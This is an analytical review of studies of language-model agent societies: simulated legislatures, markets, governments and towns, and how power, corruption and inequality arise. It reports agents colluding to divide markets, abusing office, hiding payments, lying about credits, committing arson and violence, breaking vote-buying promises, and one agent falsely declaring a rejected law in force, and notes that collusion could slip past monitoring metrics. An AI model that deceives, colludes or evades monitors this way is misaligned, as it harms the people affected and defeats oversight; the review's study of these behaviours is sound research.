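The program produces some of the difference in policies enacted. Under the minimal charter, a bill with a majority can fail at random, which simulates filibustering. Under the full charter, the program may veto actions that break the principles. So we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the text in the prompts.

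Srinivasan and Patapati write that agents under the loosest rules suppressed the opposition and entrenched their own power. The published debate contains plenty of intimidation. One legislator threatens to cut projects in her opponents' districts, and another claims to have recordings of colleagues taking kickbacks. But that session ended in gridlock, and these societies passed only about two policies in ten sessions. Power isn't concentrated in a legislature whose members threaten one another and rarely pass a bill. The paper also doesn't report whether any party lost its right to speak, or who won the elections.

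### What the personas supplied

Chen Chen, a simulated legislator, has the core belief that "power is the only currency that matters", and he says almost exactly that in the budget debate. According to his profile, he will support "temporary" authoritarian measures under pressure. In the fourth session he wants to let the treasury move money without committee approval, and by the ninth he is shouting about mandatory compliance.

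The resemblance should be interpreted carefully, because Srinivasan and Patapati compiled the published profile partly from what the agent did. But they also give the belief about power as an example of what the personas contain, and they designed the crises to activate the agents' traumas. A human actor given this part would probably make similar speeches, and we wouldn't conclude from them that the actor wanted emergency powers.

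Comparing the charters could still be informative if the same personas appear under each one. The score of 1.85 is much less informative because it may mostly reflect the script. Running the same crises with ordinary, untroubled legislators would show how much of the score comes from the personas.

The index has a related weakness. The full charter tells agents to avoid roughly the things the index counts, so a legislator could get a lower score by pursuing the same aims in more acceptable language. Human readers could check for this by judging what each bill would do to the opposition, without knowing which charter was in force.

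### Instructions and penalties

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) defines a constitution as a set of rules that binds every agent, governs how the agents make lower rules, is harder to change than those rules, and is enforced by mechanisms separate from the agents. Principles in a prompt would not meet this definition. The full charter in *Democracy-in-Silico* combines principles in prompts with some outside enforcement, so the study can't show which of them matters.

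*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language-model agent, make the same two products. In every round they choose how much of each to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms don't talk to each other, but they can see past prices, output and profits. An earlier study had found that such agents tend to divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product, so that customers face something close to a monopoly for each.

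Some firms played with no rule against collusion, while others had a constitution in their prompts that forbade collusion and market division. A third set faced enforcement by ordinary software. One program monitored output and opened a case when the market became too concentrated or a firm too specialised. Another issued warnings, took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, or suspended it from the market. Firms could earn relief by competing again.

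Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% with penalties. Collusion rated strong or worse occurred in 71.1% of runs without rules, 68.9% with the constitution and 24.4% with penalties. So the constitution made hardly any difference, even though it explicitly prohibited what the firms were doing.

This is the best evidence so far that written principles alone may fail to restrain agents, but the comparison favoured the penalties somewhat. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework, and they tried several versions of the penalties before settling on one but used a single fixed text for the constitution.

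The penalties also target the same patterns that the study uses to measure collusion. If both firms instead halved their output of both products, each would still have half of each market. Customers would pay more, but the measures of specialisation and concentration wouldn't change. The monitoring program might catch this because it also looks for firms that move in step, but it wouldn't show up in the collusion score. A fall in the score could therefore partly reflect a move to a different kind of collusion.

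Instructions had large effects in the fishing game that Rehm studied, where a few lines about duty or fair procedure changed how agents voted on expulsions. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) therefore goes too far when it draws a general maxim from the market experiment, "Build institutions, not instructions." Rehm's agents were deciding one clearly described case, while firms divide a market through many small production choices, none of which has to look like a breach. Perhaps written rules work better when an agent can recognise that it is about to break one.

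Enforcement also gives new power to whoever sets the thresholds and penalties. A director who can edit them can exempt her own agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues partly address this by publishing the rules at the start of each run and keeping a log that nobody can later alter, so an outsider could at least discover an exemption.

The courts that apply the rules may also be corrupt. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models write laws, judge cases and enforce rulings, but the researchers set how often corruption changes a verdict. Such a simulation can show how corrupt courts affect a society, but not whether agents would corrupt the courts.

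### Treasuries, central banks and parliaments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) studied whether agents would abuse public office when the simulation isn't set to make them do so. Each agent plays a whole institution, such as the treasury, the central bank or parliament, with its own goals and powers. A "game master" passes on messages, decides the outcomes of the agents' actions and updates the state of the world. The game master's instructions don't mention corruption, and it prevents any agent from forcing another to act.

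The agents work under one of three invented regimes. The "communist" one has 21 agents and concentrates authority in a small executive and a planning body. The "socialist" one has 23 agents, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission, and gives labour organisations a formal role in policy. The "federal" one has 28 agents and separates the president, Congress and the courts, with an audit office and independent regulators. Vedanta and Kumaraguru warn against reading the results as a comparison of real political systems.

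A model judge, a language model that scores other models' behaviour against a rubric, rated 28,112 transcript segments. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each segment scores from 0 to 5 for abuse of power (weighted 0.30), private benefit (0.25), concealment (0.25) and scale of harm (0.20). If a treasury agent hid a payment to an ally, for example, the segment might score 4, 3, 3 and 2, for a weighted total of 3.1.

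That total is above the threshold of 3.0. If the judge's confidence is also at least 70 out of 100, this one segment is enough for the whole run to count as a "governance failure". A narrower measure, "core corruption", counts only eight categories, such as bribery, embezzlement and favouritism. "Severe core corruption" also requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5, which corresponds to a weighted total of 3.5.

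The table shows the percentage of runs with a governance failure for four of the six models, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals are wide because each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Socialist | Communist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% (0.3–44.5) | 40% (12.2–73.8) | 80% (44.4–97.5) |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% (6.7–65.2) | 87.5% (47.3–99.7) | 75% (42.8–94.5) |
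| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% (34.8–93.3) | 100% (69.2–100) | 90% (55.5–99.7) |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 100% (69.2–100) | 100% (69.2–100) | 90% (55.5–99.7) |

The socialist regime usually does best. With Claude, it failed in one run out of ten, compared with eight out of ten for the federal regime. If the regime made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

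The communist regime does worse than the federal one with GPT-5-mini and better with Claude. This may mean models respond differently to the same institutions, or it may be noise. Even the gap with Claude, four failures versus eight, would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

### Does structure matter more than the model?

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail nearly everywhere. Structure does matter more for Claude and GPT-5-mini. Their average failure rate ranges from 20% in the socialist regime to 77.5% in the federal one, a gap of 57.5 percentage points. Averaged over the three regimes, the two models' failure rates differ by only 21 points.

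The result reverses when the two smallest Qwen models are included, though neither fails on every measure. The regimes then range from 52.5% to about 84% and the models from 43% to 97%, so a government would have good reason to care whether it used Claude or a small Qwen model. Leaving out models that always fail also favours the conclusion, because the regime made no difference for those models.

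The explanation for the exceptions doesn't fit the results well either. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm weak institutions, and they cite the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 100% on all three measures in every regime. If that were right, the 9-billion-parameter version should be at least as bad. It also had a governance failure in every run, but its rate of severe core corruption was 50% in the socialist regime and 80% in the communist one. Claude and GPT-5-mini are much more capable than both Qwen models and failed less often. A weak model might instead produce corrupt-looking behaviour because it loses track of its role or repeats what other agents have written.

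These results don't support dividing power as such, either. The federal regime has the most explicit checks and balances, yet it did about as badly as the centralised one. It too has the distributed authority and collective oversight that Vedanta and Kumaraguru credit for the socialist regime's success. The regimes also differ in their economies, institutional goals and number of agents. An agent playing a ministry of social welfare may behave better than one playing a ministry of commerce, whoever supervises it. A cleaner experiment would keep the same 28 institutions and change only whether Congress can block a payment.

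The federal regime is also a poor test of what separate branches could do, because a single model plays every institution in a run. If three bodies each miss 20% of abuses, all three will miss 0.8% of them when their errors are independent and 20% when they always miss the same ones.

The measure's counting method may also exaggerate failures. If all the segments came from the 180 runs in the main results, each run had about 156 segments. A judge that wrongly flagged one segment in 200 would find a governance failure in about 54% of entirely honest runs. Regimes whose agents produce longer transcripts would also look worse.

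Vedanta and Kumaraguru checked the judge against human readers on 200 segments. Readers agreed with 82% of the judge's corruption labels, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments that readers considered corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer from this that their rates are slightly too low. That may be right for the share of corrupt segments, but a run counts as a failure after one flagged segment, so false alarms could raise the run-level rates. Human checks of whole runs would show whether they did.

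### Corruption is not concentration

Corruption and concentration of power can occur separately. An official who takes a bribe, or a case officer in the benefits agency who favours a friend's claim, is corrupt but may gain no lasting power over anyone. A leader can take control of every office without receiving any money, and a lawful rule that sends every appeal to the agency's director also concentrates power.

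The rubric does include categories close to concentration of power, such as manipulating elections, capturing the state and obstructing audits. But the two core-corruption measures exclude these, and the broad measure combines them with everything else. Subtracting core corruption from the broad measure gives a rough indication of how often they occurred. With Claude in the communist regime, 40% of the ten runs had a governance failure but only 10% had core corruption, so the judge must have flagged three runs only for non-core categories. Agents in those runs may have interfered with elections or audits, or they may have misused information or enforced a rule selectively.

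The study also can't show whether a charter helps. Its strict charter reads "No bribes. Disclose conflicts. Cite rules. No collusion." The paper claims that light safeguards reduce risk in some settings, but it gives no results for runs with the charter, and its table of planned comparisons marks the charter test as not run.

### Giving each branch to someone different

Some developers propose separating powers in the software that agents use. AgentCity is a design for an economy in which agents with different human owners work together. Agents make the operating rules, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite.

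A proposed rule needs at least five agents as sponsors. The agents then discuss it for up to three rounds and rank the options, with one vote per agent and a quorum of 60%. Software checks the winning option against limits that humans have set, such as a maximum budget, and turns it into a contract. Agents bid to do the resulting work, and the contract controls how each job proceeds. A panel of at least five humans can freeze an agent, impose penalties or amend the constitution. Every agent has a registered human owner, who pays for its violations.

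Under this arrangement, no single agent writes a rule, applies it and judges its own compliance. The agents also can't change their legislative procedures.

Elite closure could still appear in the market for work. AgentCity scores each bid by

0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget),

where reputation and fit lie between 0 and 1. Take two agents with a fit of 0.8, a newcomer with the starting reputation of 0.5 and an established agent with 0.9. The established agent is ahead by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.192. To make that up, the newcomer has to offer a price that is lower by 48% of the whole budget. Successful agents keep their reputation by winning more work, so newcomers may struggle to catch up even if they are just as good. AgentCity also has a fairness rule, but it would let one agent take up to about 63% of the work.

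Some of the most influential positions aren't elected. Four clerk agents register members, run the debates, supply the evidence and translate decisions into contracts. AgentCity restricts what each clerk may do but otherwise assumes it is trustworthy. Michels would have looked for oligarchy here, since officials who prepare the agenda and the facts can influence a vote without breaking any rule. The human panel matters even more, because the design has no defence left if the panel becomes corrupt and most agents also act in bad faith.

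AgentCity's developers have published a plan to test it with 200 agents over 200 rounds. One experiment compares rules written in prompts with the same rules enforced by contracts, which would show whether the result from the simulated market holds elsewhere. Another adds five agents that vote as a bloc, to see whether the system detects them. The developers say these experiments are still in progress, and they have completed only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. Even the full test would replace the human judges with a program that follows fixed rules, so it couldn't show whether real people would have the time or courage to overrule profitable agents.

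*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a related and much larger system. Its legislative branch sets the terms of each job, its execution branch does the work inside protected hardware, and its judicial branch checks the output before anyone can use it. Serious disputes go to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a body that runs through blockchain software. The paper illustrates the system with an imagined international payment and reports no experiment on whether the separation of powers works.

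Ruan points to a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and accumulated wealth much faster than honest ones. He attributes this to a lack of institutional enforcement. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the same economy with enforcement.

The developer has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the system includes its own digital token, $NETX. NetX's *III. The Big Idea* makes the old constitutional argument that nobody should make the law, enforce it and also judge compliance. NetX's *X. The Road Ahead* presents NetX as the builder of a government for AI agents.

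If this system spread, its developer could, as the supplier, gain power that the three branches don't check, because someone has to maintain the software they all run on. The token could also concentrate power. Ruan proposes a tax on monopolies, but if votes in the Judicial DAO depend on how many tokens a member holds, a few rich holders could control the branch that judges everyone else.

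## Open-ended agent societies left to govern themselves

AgentCity sets up its institutions before any agent arrives. In other experiments, researchers give agents a shared environment and a way to make collective decisions, then let them decide how to use them. The researchers don't tell the agents to form alliances, tax one another or expel troublemakers. If power still concentrates in a few hands, that result is more interesting than a simulated minister following a script, but it is harder to explain because so much happens at once.

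### Earlier agent societies

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated village of 25 agents, at Stanford. Each agent recorded what it saw and did, scored its memories for importance, and periodically drew more general conclusions from them. This was enough for the agents to spread invitations to a party and for some of them to turn up. But the agents had no way to make binding decisions, so researchers couldn't use Smallville to measure whether any of them gained authority over the others. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulation also ran for no more than seven simulated days.

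In 2024, Project Sid, by the company Altera, put much larger populations of agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took up specialised jobs, managed shared resources and spread a religion. But the four-hour run was too short to show whether an early advantage lasts. Every agent also used a model from the same supplier, so the project couldn't show whether other models would have built a different society.

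*Artificial Leviathan*, by Gordon Dai and colleagues (2024), was more directly about power. Its agents began in the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, with no authority to stop them from robbing one another. After a period of conflict they ceded authority, apparently by consent, to one agent as absolute sovereign, and then mostly cooperated. Dai and colleagues built the experiment around Hobbes's theory, and Zhang and Shang (2026) note in *AI Agent Economics* that it gave the agents psychological drives, so we can't tell whether agents without those drives would have wanted a sovereign. The peace that followed also doesn't show whether the subjects could have removed a bad ruler.

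### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence AI's platform, Emergence World, runs for longer and gives votes serious consequences. Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of ten agents for fifteen days each. Four towns each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Each town had the same ten roles, such as resource strategist and conflict mediator. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as walking around, sending messages, publishing blog posts, searching the internet and punching another agent.

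An agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with only three. It can earn more by presenting its achievements at a regular meeting where the others vote on who deserves a grant. It can also beg for credits or steal them. The rules prohibit theft, violence and arson, but agents have tools that let them do all three.

Any agent can propose a law at the town hall, and it passes once 70% of all agents, including the proposer, support it. In a town of ten, a proposer needs six more votes, and four opponents can block the law. A successful proposal can amend the constitution, move credits, add a tool, create an agent or delete one. Deleting an agent also removes its vote, which makes the next deletion easier. Seven allies have exactly 70% of the votes in a town of ten but 78% after deleting one opponent, so in principle they could delete all their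 critics.

The towns don't elect anyone to office, so they can't reproduce the long incumbencies of the Hierarchical Game. Any concentration of power would have to appear in who wins votes, who holds the credits and who survives.

The table gives the main outcomes. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, because the paper shows them only in a chart.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour of proposals | Articles added to the constitution | Inequality of credits (Gini index) |
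|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 55–85% | 15 | 0.59 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 55–85% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 | – |

Neither of the towns that died out lasted long enough for anyone to entrench themselves. In Grok's town, the first punch was returned immediately, and within 75 minutes a third agent had joined in with threats and theft. Everyone was dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed one another, but nobody voted on the proposals that reached their town hall. They also neglected the actions they needed to stay alive and died within a week.

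The crime totals are rough. The paper's breakdown by agent for the mixed town adds up to 237 offences instead of 352, and neither document explains the difference.

One run per condition can't show whether a result reflects the model's tendencies or chance. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they report one "representative" run of each and don't say how many others there were. If a model's towns die out 90% of the time, a single run still has a 10% chance of producing a healthy town. Even if all ten agents survived in each of three runs, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a model whose towns survive only 37% of the time. The ten agents in a town also don't count as ten separate tests, because a single punch on the first evening can change how all of them behave afterwards.

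The models were also cheap, and Grok ran in a version without extended reasoning. Emergence AI has since used the project's online repository, *Emergence World*, to announce a second season with stronger models. Akkil and colleagues advise against ranking the models by these results. The towns are more useful as examples of what can happen when agents govern themselves.

### What near-unanimous votes mean

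Claude's town kept making laws until the end of the run. On the first day, its residents approved a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores. In total, they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call an approval rate above 85% a "rubber stamp", but add that the high number of votes suggests active engagement.

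Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* reported that the town passed 98% of its proposals. That can't be right if every law needed six votes besides the proposer's. Passing 57 of the 58 proposals would have taken 342 supporting votes, more than the town cast in total. With about 325 votes in favour, at most 54 proposals could have passed, so a few failed for lack of votes even though hardly anyone opposed them.

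Gizmodo also reported that Gemini's town rejected 27% of its 26 proposals. This, too, is probably the percentage of individual votes cast against proposals, since the remaining 73% falls within the range Emergence AI gives for votes in favour. Gemini's residents did oppose one another far more often than Claude's did, but we can't infer how many laws they blocked, because three residents in a town of ten can vote against every proposal without blocking any.

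The agents in Claude's town may have voted almost unanimously because they agreed. The early laws sound reasonable, and ten copies of one model may find the same arguments convincing. The agents may instead have gone along with proposals they privately thought were bad. Or perhaps nobody considered opposing anything, because most laws placed little burden on the voters and no resident had taken on the job of looking for objections.

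The prompts told agents to weigh each proposal's advantages and drawbacks instead of voting for everything, and the constitution required independent judgement. An agent that followed these instructions should therefore have dissented now and then. But getting a proposal accepted also restored an agent's "influence", one of the needs it had to maintain, while supporting someone else's proposal carried no penalty. This gave every agent a reason to approve the others' proposals and expect the same in return, without anyone having to propose a deal.

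The voting rule may have hidden some opposition. Voting ended automatically once a proposal had enough support, and the 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, just under the six needed to pass. Up to three of the nine potential voters might therefore not have voted on a given successful law. Closing the vote early would hide little opposition, however, if opponents voted as promptly as supporters. If three of the nine opposed a law and all nine voted in random order, an average of 2.6 opponents would have their votes recorded before the sixth supporter voted. So the rule can explain the missing opposition only if opponents tended to wait or not vote.

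Two experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could ask each agent for a private assessment of a proposal before it learns who wrote it or how others voted. If the agents' private assessments match their votes, they probably agree, but if they criticise a proposal in private and then vote for it, they are complying. Researchers could also instruct one resident to argue against every proposal. A sharp fall in approval would suggest that the earlier majorities depended on nobody arguing against the proposals.

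The most relevant test for concentration of power would be to propose a plainly dangerous law, such as one giving a single agent the sole right to make proposals from then on. A town that approves hundreds of ordinary measures but rejects this one has a working check on power, even if it seldom uses it. There is no such check if the town approves the law as readily as it would approve a reputation system.

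The existing logs could also show whether agents settled disputes before voting, since agents can comment on proposals and authors can revise them. If objections regularly led to changes, the 98% approval rate may reflect successful negotiation. Akkil and colleagues don't report whether this happened, or whether the residents obeyed the 32 articles they added to the constitution. Writing those articles would have given the residents little power if nobody followed them.

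Claude's town lacked opposition even though its residents had conflicting interests. The same residents who approved each other's laws also deceived each other over money, and their town had more confirmed deception than any other. A model judge looked for lies in every logged action, and Akkil and colleagues checked its findings against the record of credits. They confirmed 18 messages in which an agent begged for credits, falsely claiming to have none, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's. These counts exaggerate the number of separate lies, because one false plea to five neighbours counts five times. The judge flagged nothing in Claude's town until the tenth day, so an experiment that ended before then would have missed the deception.

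### The alliance between Flora and Mira

The mixed town had more open conflict. Its most powerful alliance, judged by its effect on everyone else, was between Flora, the resource strategist, and Mira, the behaviour analyst, who both ran on Gemini. Together they committed 216 of the 237 offences in the breakdown by agent. Flora burned three buildings on day 4 and twelve more on day 12.

The prompts gave Flora and Mira some encouragement. Flora's recommended using resources "to build loyalty or destabilize rivals", and every agent could regain influence by punching or intimidating others. But Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed only three offences, even though it was instructed to create conflict through physical confrontations. Neither the model nor the role is enough to explain what Flora and Mira did. They may have encouraged each other, but a single run can't confirm that.

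It is also unclear how much political power the pair had. Akkil and colleagues don't report how many of their proposals passed, and burning the library didn't give them control of the town hall. Flora did try to claim legal authority it lacked. After the town rejected "Article 15", Flora announced that it was in force. If enough residents had believed this, Flora would in effect have made law without winning the vote. But any resident could look up the record, so the claim was easier to expose than a false statement by the only official with access to it.

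Other agents first responded outside the law. After Flora burned the home of Kade, a risk researcher running on Claude, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the agent with the same role in Claude's town committed none. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts with the norms of those around it. They may be right, but Kade could also have kept the same standards throughout and reacted to a provocation that never arose in Claude's town, where nobody burned down houses.

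ThePrint, an Indian news site that cites The Guardian, reports that other agents eventually drafted an "agent removal act" because the pair's behaviour worried them. Mira broke with Flora and cast the decisive vote for its own deletion when the town voted on removing it. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", according to Emergence AI.

The residents thus had a way to break up the alliance and used it. But they reached the required 70% only with Mira's own vote, so Mira could have stayed by withholding it. The high threshold protects a destructive pair from deletion just as well as it protects a harmless minority. Other towns couldn't count on an agent voting for its own deletion, since agents playing Rehm's harshest fishing game rarely voted to expel themselves.

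Seven of the ten residents were dead by the end, so crime may have levelled off in the later days simply because few agents were left to commit it. Akkil and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the behaviour had run its course, or the town had developed some restraint.

The mixed town's three survivors had very unequal wealth but equal votes. A Gini index for three people can't exceed 0.67 on the usual formula, so the town's 0.59 implies that one survivor held about nine-tenths of the credits. Inequality was much milder in the Claude town than its 0.48 might suggest next to that figure, because it had ten agents. The rich survivor in the mixed town still couldn't outvote either of the others. Two votes out of three is only 67%, so if the 70% rule counted only living agents, every law needed all three votes.

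The survivors also approved a proposal to create a new agent called Lux, adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. The Town Hall Administrator, a system agent that the residents can't see, reviews proposals and implements those that pass. It had marked this one as done. The residents had voted to admit a newcomer and the software had failed to create it, but someone who only counted new members would think an elite had closed the town to outsiders. In a real institution, whoever maintained such software could keep newcomers out without taking part in a vote.

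Emergence AI concludes that training alone can't keep agents within bounds and that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures. Gizmodo points out that the company offers such a product. The company's towns can't support the conclusion, because none of them ran with the safeguards the company recommends.

### An economy with an elected allocator

Emergence World has so many tools, needs and locations that it is hard to trace an outcome to any one rule. Zhang and Shang built a much simpler society where they could change a single power and repeat the comparison. Six identical agents live for up to 25 days, each starting with 38 units of energy. They lose 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to their language model, and any agent that runs out is eliminated. Every day the program offers three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and checks the solutions automatically.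 The agents can talk, vote, stand for leader and give each other energy, but nobody tells them to trade, keep promises or share.

In the main experiment, agents averaged about 23 model calls a day, so each needed nearly 5 units a day to keep running. An agent that never gets work lasts about eight days, and solving the easiest puzzle adds about three more. Whoever decides which agents may attempt the puzzles therefore has considerable power over the rest.

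Zhang and Shang ran twelve worlds for this comparison, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. In six worlds, the election winner assigned the puzzles. In the other six, the winner was a figurehead and the program assigned the puzzles at random. Both groups had the same campaigns, votes and title for the winner, so the comparison separates the effect of controlling work assignments from the effect of having a leader.

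Real authority made the agents more unequal. The main measure averages two Gini indices, one for the tasks each agent has received and one for its energy. With an allocator, it was 0.085 higher overall, 0.122 higher in the GPT worlds and 0.047 higher in the DeepSeek worlds. The p-value was 0.025, exactly the maximum Zhang and Shang had registered for the test. Leaders with real power also assigned themselves more of the work than figureheads received by random draw.

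Nearly all the increase came from energy, where inequality rose by 0.15, compared with only 0.02 for access to tasks. The energy measure counts dead agents as having none, so it partly reflects who died. The average agent lived 11 of the 25 days, and the twelve worlds solved only 62 puzzles in total. The allocators were managing shrinking, struggling groups, in which one more survivor could noticeably change the result.

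The allocators also organised work better than random assignment did. They left work unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest period that any agent went without a task was 1.5 days shorter. Voters can therefore have a reason to keep leaders who favour themselves.

Candidates promised other agents access to tasks only when the office they sought came with the power to allocate them. Zhang and Shang found no such promises in worlds with figureheads. In the six worlds with allocators, they found ten, of which four were kept, and three completed exchanges of votes for work. In one case, a candidate offered another agent a task and first choice of category in return for its support. The candidate won, gave the work to three others, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." As in the Hierarchical Game, agents tried to buy votes, and the voters couldn't be sure of getting what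 they were promised.

The most frequent office holder led for an average of 55% of the time in allocator worlds, where leaders had power, and 45% in figurehead worlds. With six worlds of each kind, this difference is too small to show that allocators entrenched themselves.

Zhang and Shang also tried to find out how little an agent economy needs. They ran one world with elections, energy and the ability to make gifts, but no productive work, and no agent gave anything to another. They infer that these conditions weren't enough to produce exchange. The inference is shaky because they ran only one such world, and its agents all died from exceeding a separate limit on model calls while they still had energy, so a gift of energy couldn't have saved them. In the twelve worlds with work, agents made 86 transfers, 32 of which lifted the recipient above the next day's charge. Two of those twelve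 worlds had no transfers, so a single run with work could also have given the wrong impression.

In another four worlds, the leader still allocated tasks, but energy became a mere number, and running out had no effect. Every agent survived. Transfers almost disappeared, falling from 41 in the matched worlds to one, since there was no longer anyone to rescue. The fight over work intensified. Candidates made 36 promises of access, and 89 elections had more than one contender. All the growth in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds, so the bargaining may say more about that model than about agents in general. (Removing the instruction to survive, or replacing political words with neutral symbols, changed far less.)

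Leadership also changed hands more often in these worlds, with the most frequent leader in power only 30% of the time. But access to work became less equal. On half of the days with allocations, the tasks went to agents who had already received more of them than those left out, compared with about 15% in the matched worlds. The longest exclusion from work also grew by nearly four days. The lack of deaths explains some of this, because more candidates were alive to share the office, and agents that would have died without work survived and were still passed over. Even so, an observer who looked only at elections would have seen competition and regular turnover, and missed that the same agents kept getting the work.

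## How influence concentrates in large groups of working agents

Work can also end up with a few agents when no leader assigns it. Agents in a large group read one another's output and choose what to respond to, and those choices may keep favouring the same agents. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) examines this in groups of 8 to 512 agents and concludes that an intellectual elite emerges and becomes more dominant as the group grows.

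### Claims, cascades and contribution shares

The agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini in the main runs, with the same basic prompt and tools. Software controlled which agents could communicate with each other. In a chain, each agent deals only with its neighbours. In a star, all messages pass through one central agent, and in a fully connected group any agent can respond to any other. Venkatesh and Cui used seven such layouts and about 400 tasks for roughly 98,000 runs of 20 steps each, from which they extracted over 1.5 million interactions.

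A claim is a piece of reasoning an agent produces, such as a proposed answer or an objection. In the benefits agency, an auditor agent might claim that case officers wrongly refuse one application in ten. A second agent revises the estimate, a third disputes it, a fourth delegates part of the checking to a fifth, and someone merges their conclusions. A cascade is the original claim and every claim that descends from it.

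The top-k contribution share is the proportion of a cascade's claims that its k most active agents wrote. Suppose 20 agents write 100 claims, and the two most active write 45 of them. The top tenth of the group then has a 45% share. If each agent had written five claims, that share would be 10%.

### How early attention attracts more

Venkatesh and Cui explain unequal shares by preferential attachment, a process in which things that are already popular attract most of the new attention. In their model, an agent that is looking for something to work on picks claim i with probability

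xᵢ^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β + …),

where xᵢ is the number of times agents have already revised, disputed, merged or otherwise built on that claim. The exponent β measures how strongly past attention attracts more.

Suppose agents have built on one claim eight times and on two others once each. If β is 0, past attention makes no difference, and each claim has a one in three chance of being picked next. If β is 1, the first claim has an 80% chance. Each pick adds to its count and raises its chance of being picked again. The agents that wrote it also get more work, because they respond as others dispute and revise it.

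The measured effect was much weaker than in the example with β = 1. GPT-4o-mini had a β of 0.16, which gives the first claim a 41% chance. A claim with ten times the past attention of another was about 45% more likely to attract the next response. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the four models tested, β was 0.07 and the advantage was about 17%.

Groups of agents running on models with a higher β also divided the work more unequally. The busiest tenth of agents did 25% of the work with GPT-4o-mini, 23% with Qwen 2.5 72B, 19% with Llama 3.1 70B and 14% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The correlation between β and this share is 0.97, but it comes from only four models, which also differ in capability. If more capable models do concentrate work more, the newer models that institutions now use could produce larger differences than these.

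It's also unclear whether early attention caused the later attention, since a good claim would attract both on its merits. To test this, researchers could add a few artificial responses to randomly chosen new claims and check whether those claims go on to attract more genuine responses than the others.

The instructions may have contributed too. Venkatesh and Cui describe the basic prompt as neutral about strategy, but it tells agents to build on useful earlier reasoning instead of repeating it. One of the seven layouts also uses reputation to select whom an agent consults, which gives well-regarded agents an advantage by design.

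### How unequal the work became

Contributions were more unequal in larger groups.

| Number of agents | Share of work done by the busiest tenth | Gini index of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

In the largest groups, which had 512 agents, about 51 agents (a tenth of the group) did 29% of the work. That is uneven, but far from a few agents doing everything. The figure for groups of eight is hard to interpret because a tenth of eight is less than one agent, and one agent's equal share would be 12.5%.

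Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the text, the busiest tenth's share is up to 24 percentage points above an equal share, but the 29% in the table is only 19 points above. One table lists 411,300 measurements of total effort per cascade, while another lists about 170,000. The general trend may well hold despite these discrepancies, but the exact figures warrant some caution.

A bigger problem is the comparison with equal shares, because some agents would be busier than others even if they were picked at random. Across the GPT-4o-mini runs, 81% of agents were active and the busiest tenth did 25% of the work. If a program picked agents at random just often enough for 81% to act at least once, each agent would act about 1.7 times on average, and the busiest tenth would do around 26% of the work. So chance alone could produce the observed share if agents averaged only one or two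 claims each. If they averaged 20, chance would give the busiest tenth only about 14%. The paper's tables don't list the number of claims per agent, so we can't tell how much of the inequality needs another explanation.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the differences between layouts. With GPT-4o-mini, the busiest tenth of agents did 17% of the work in chains, 21% in hierarchies, and 32% in both stars and fully connected groups. Work can be expected to gather around the centre of a star, but it was just as concentrated in the fully connected groups, which had no centre, perhaps because every agent could see and join the most active discussions. If an agency abolished its reporting lines and let every agent talk to every other, the work might therefore become less evenly shared. Hierarchies also solved more tasks than fully connected groups, 53% compared with 48%.

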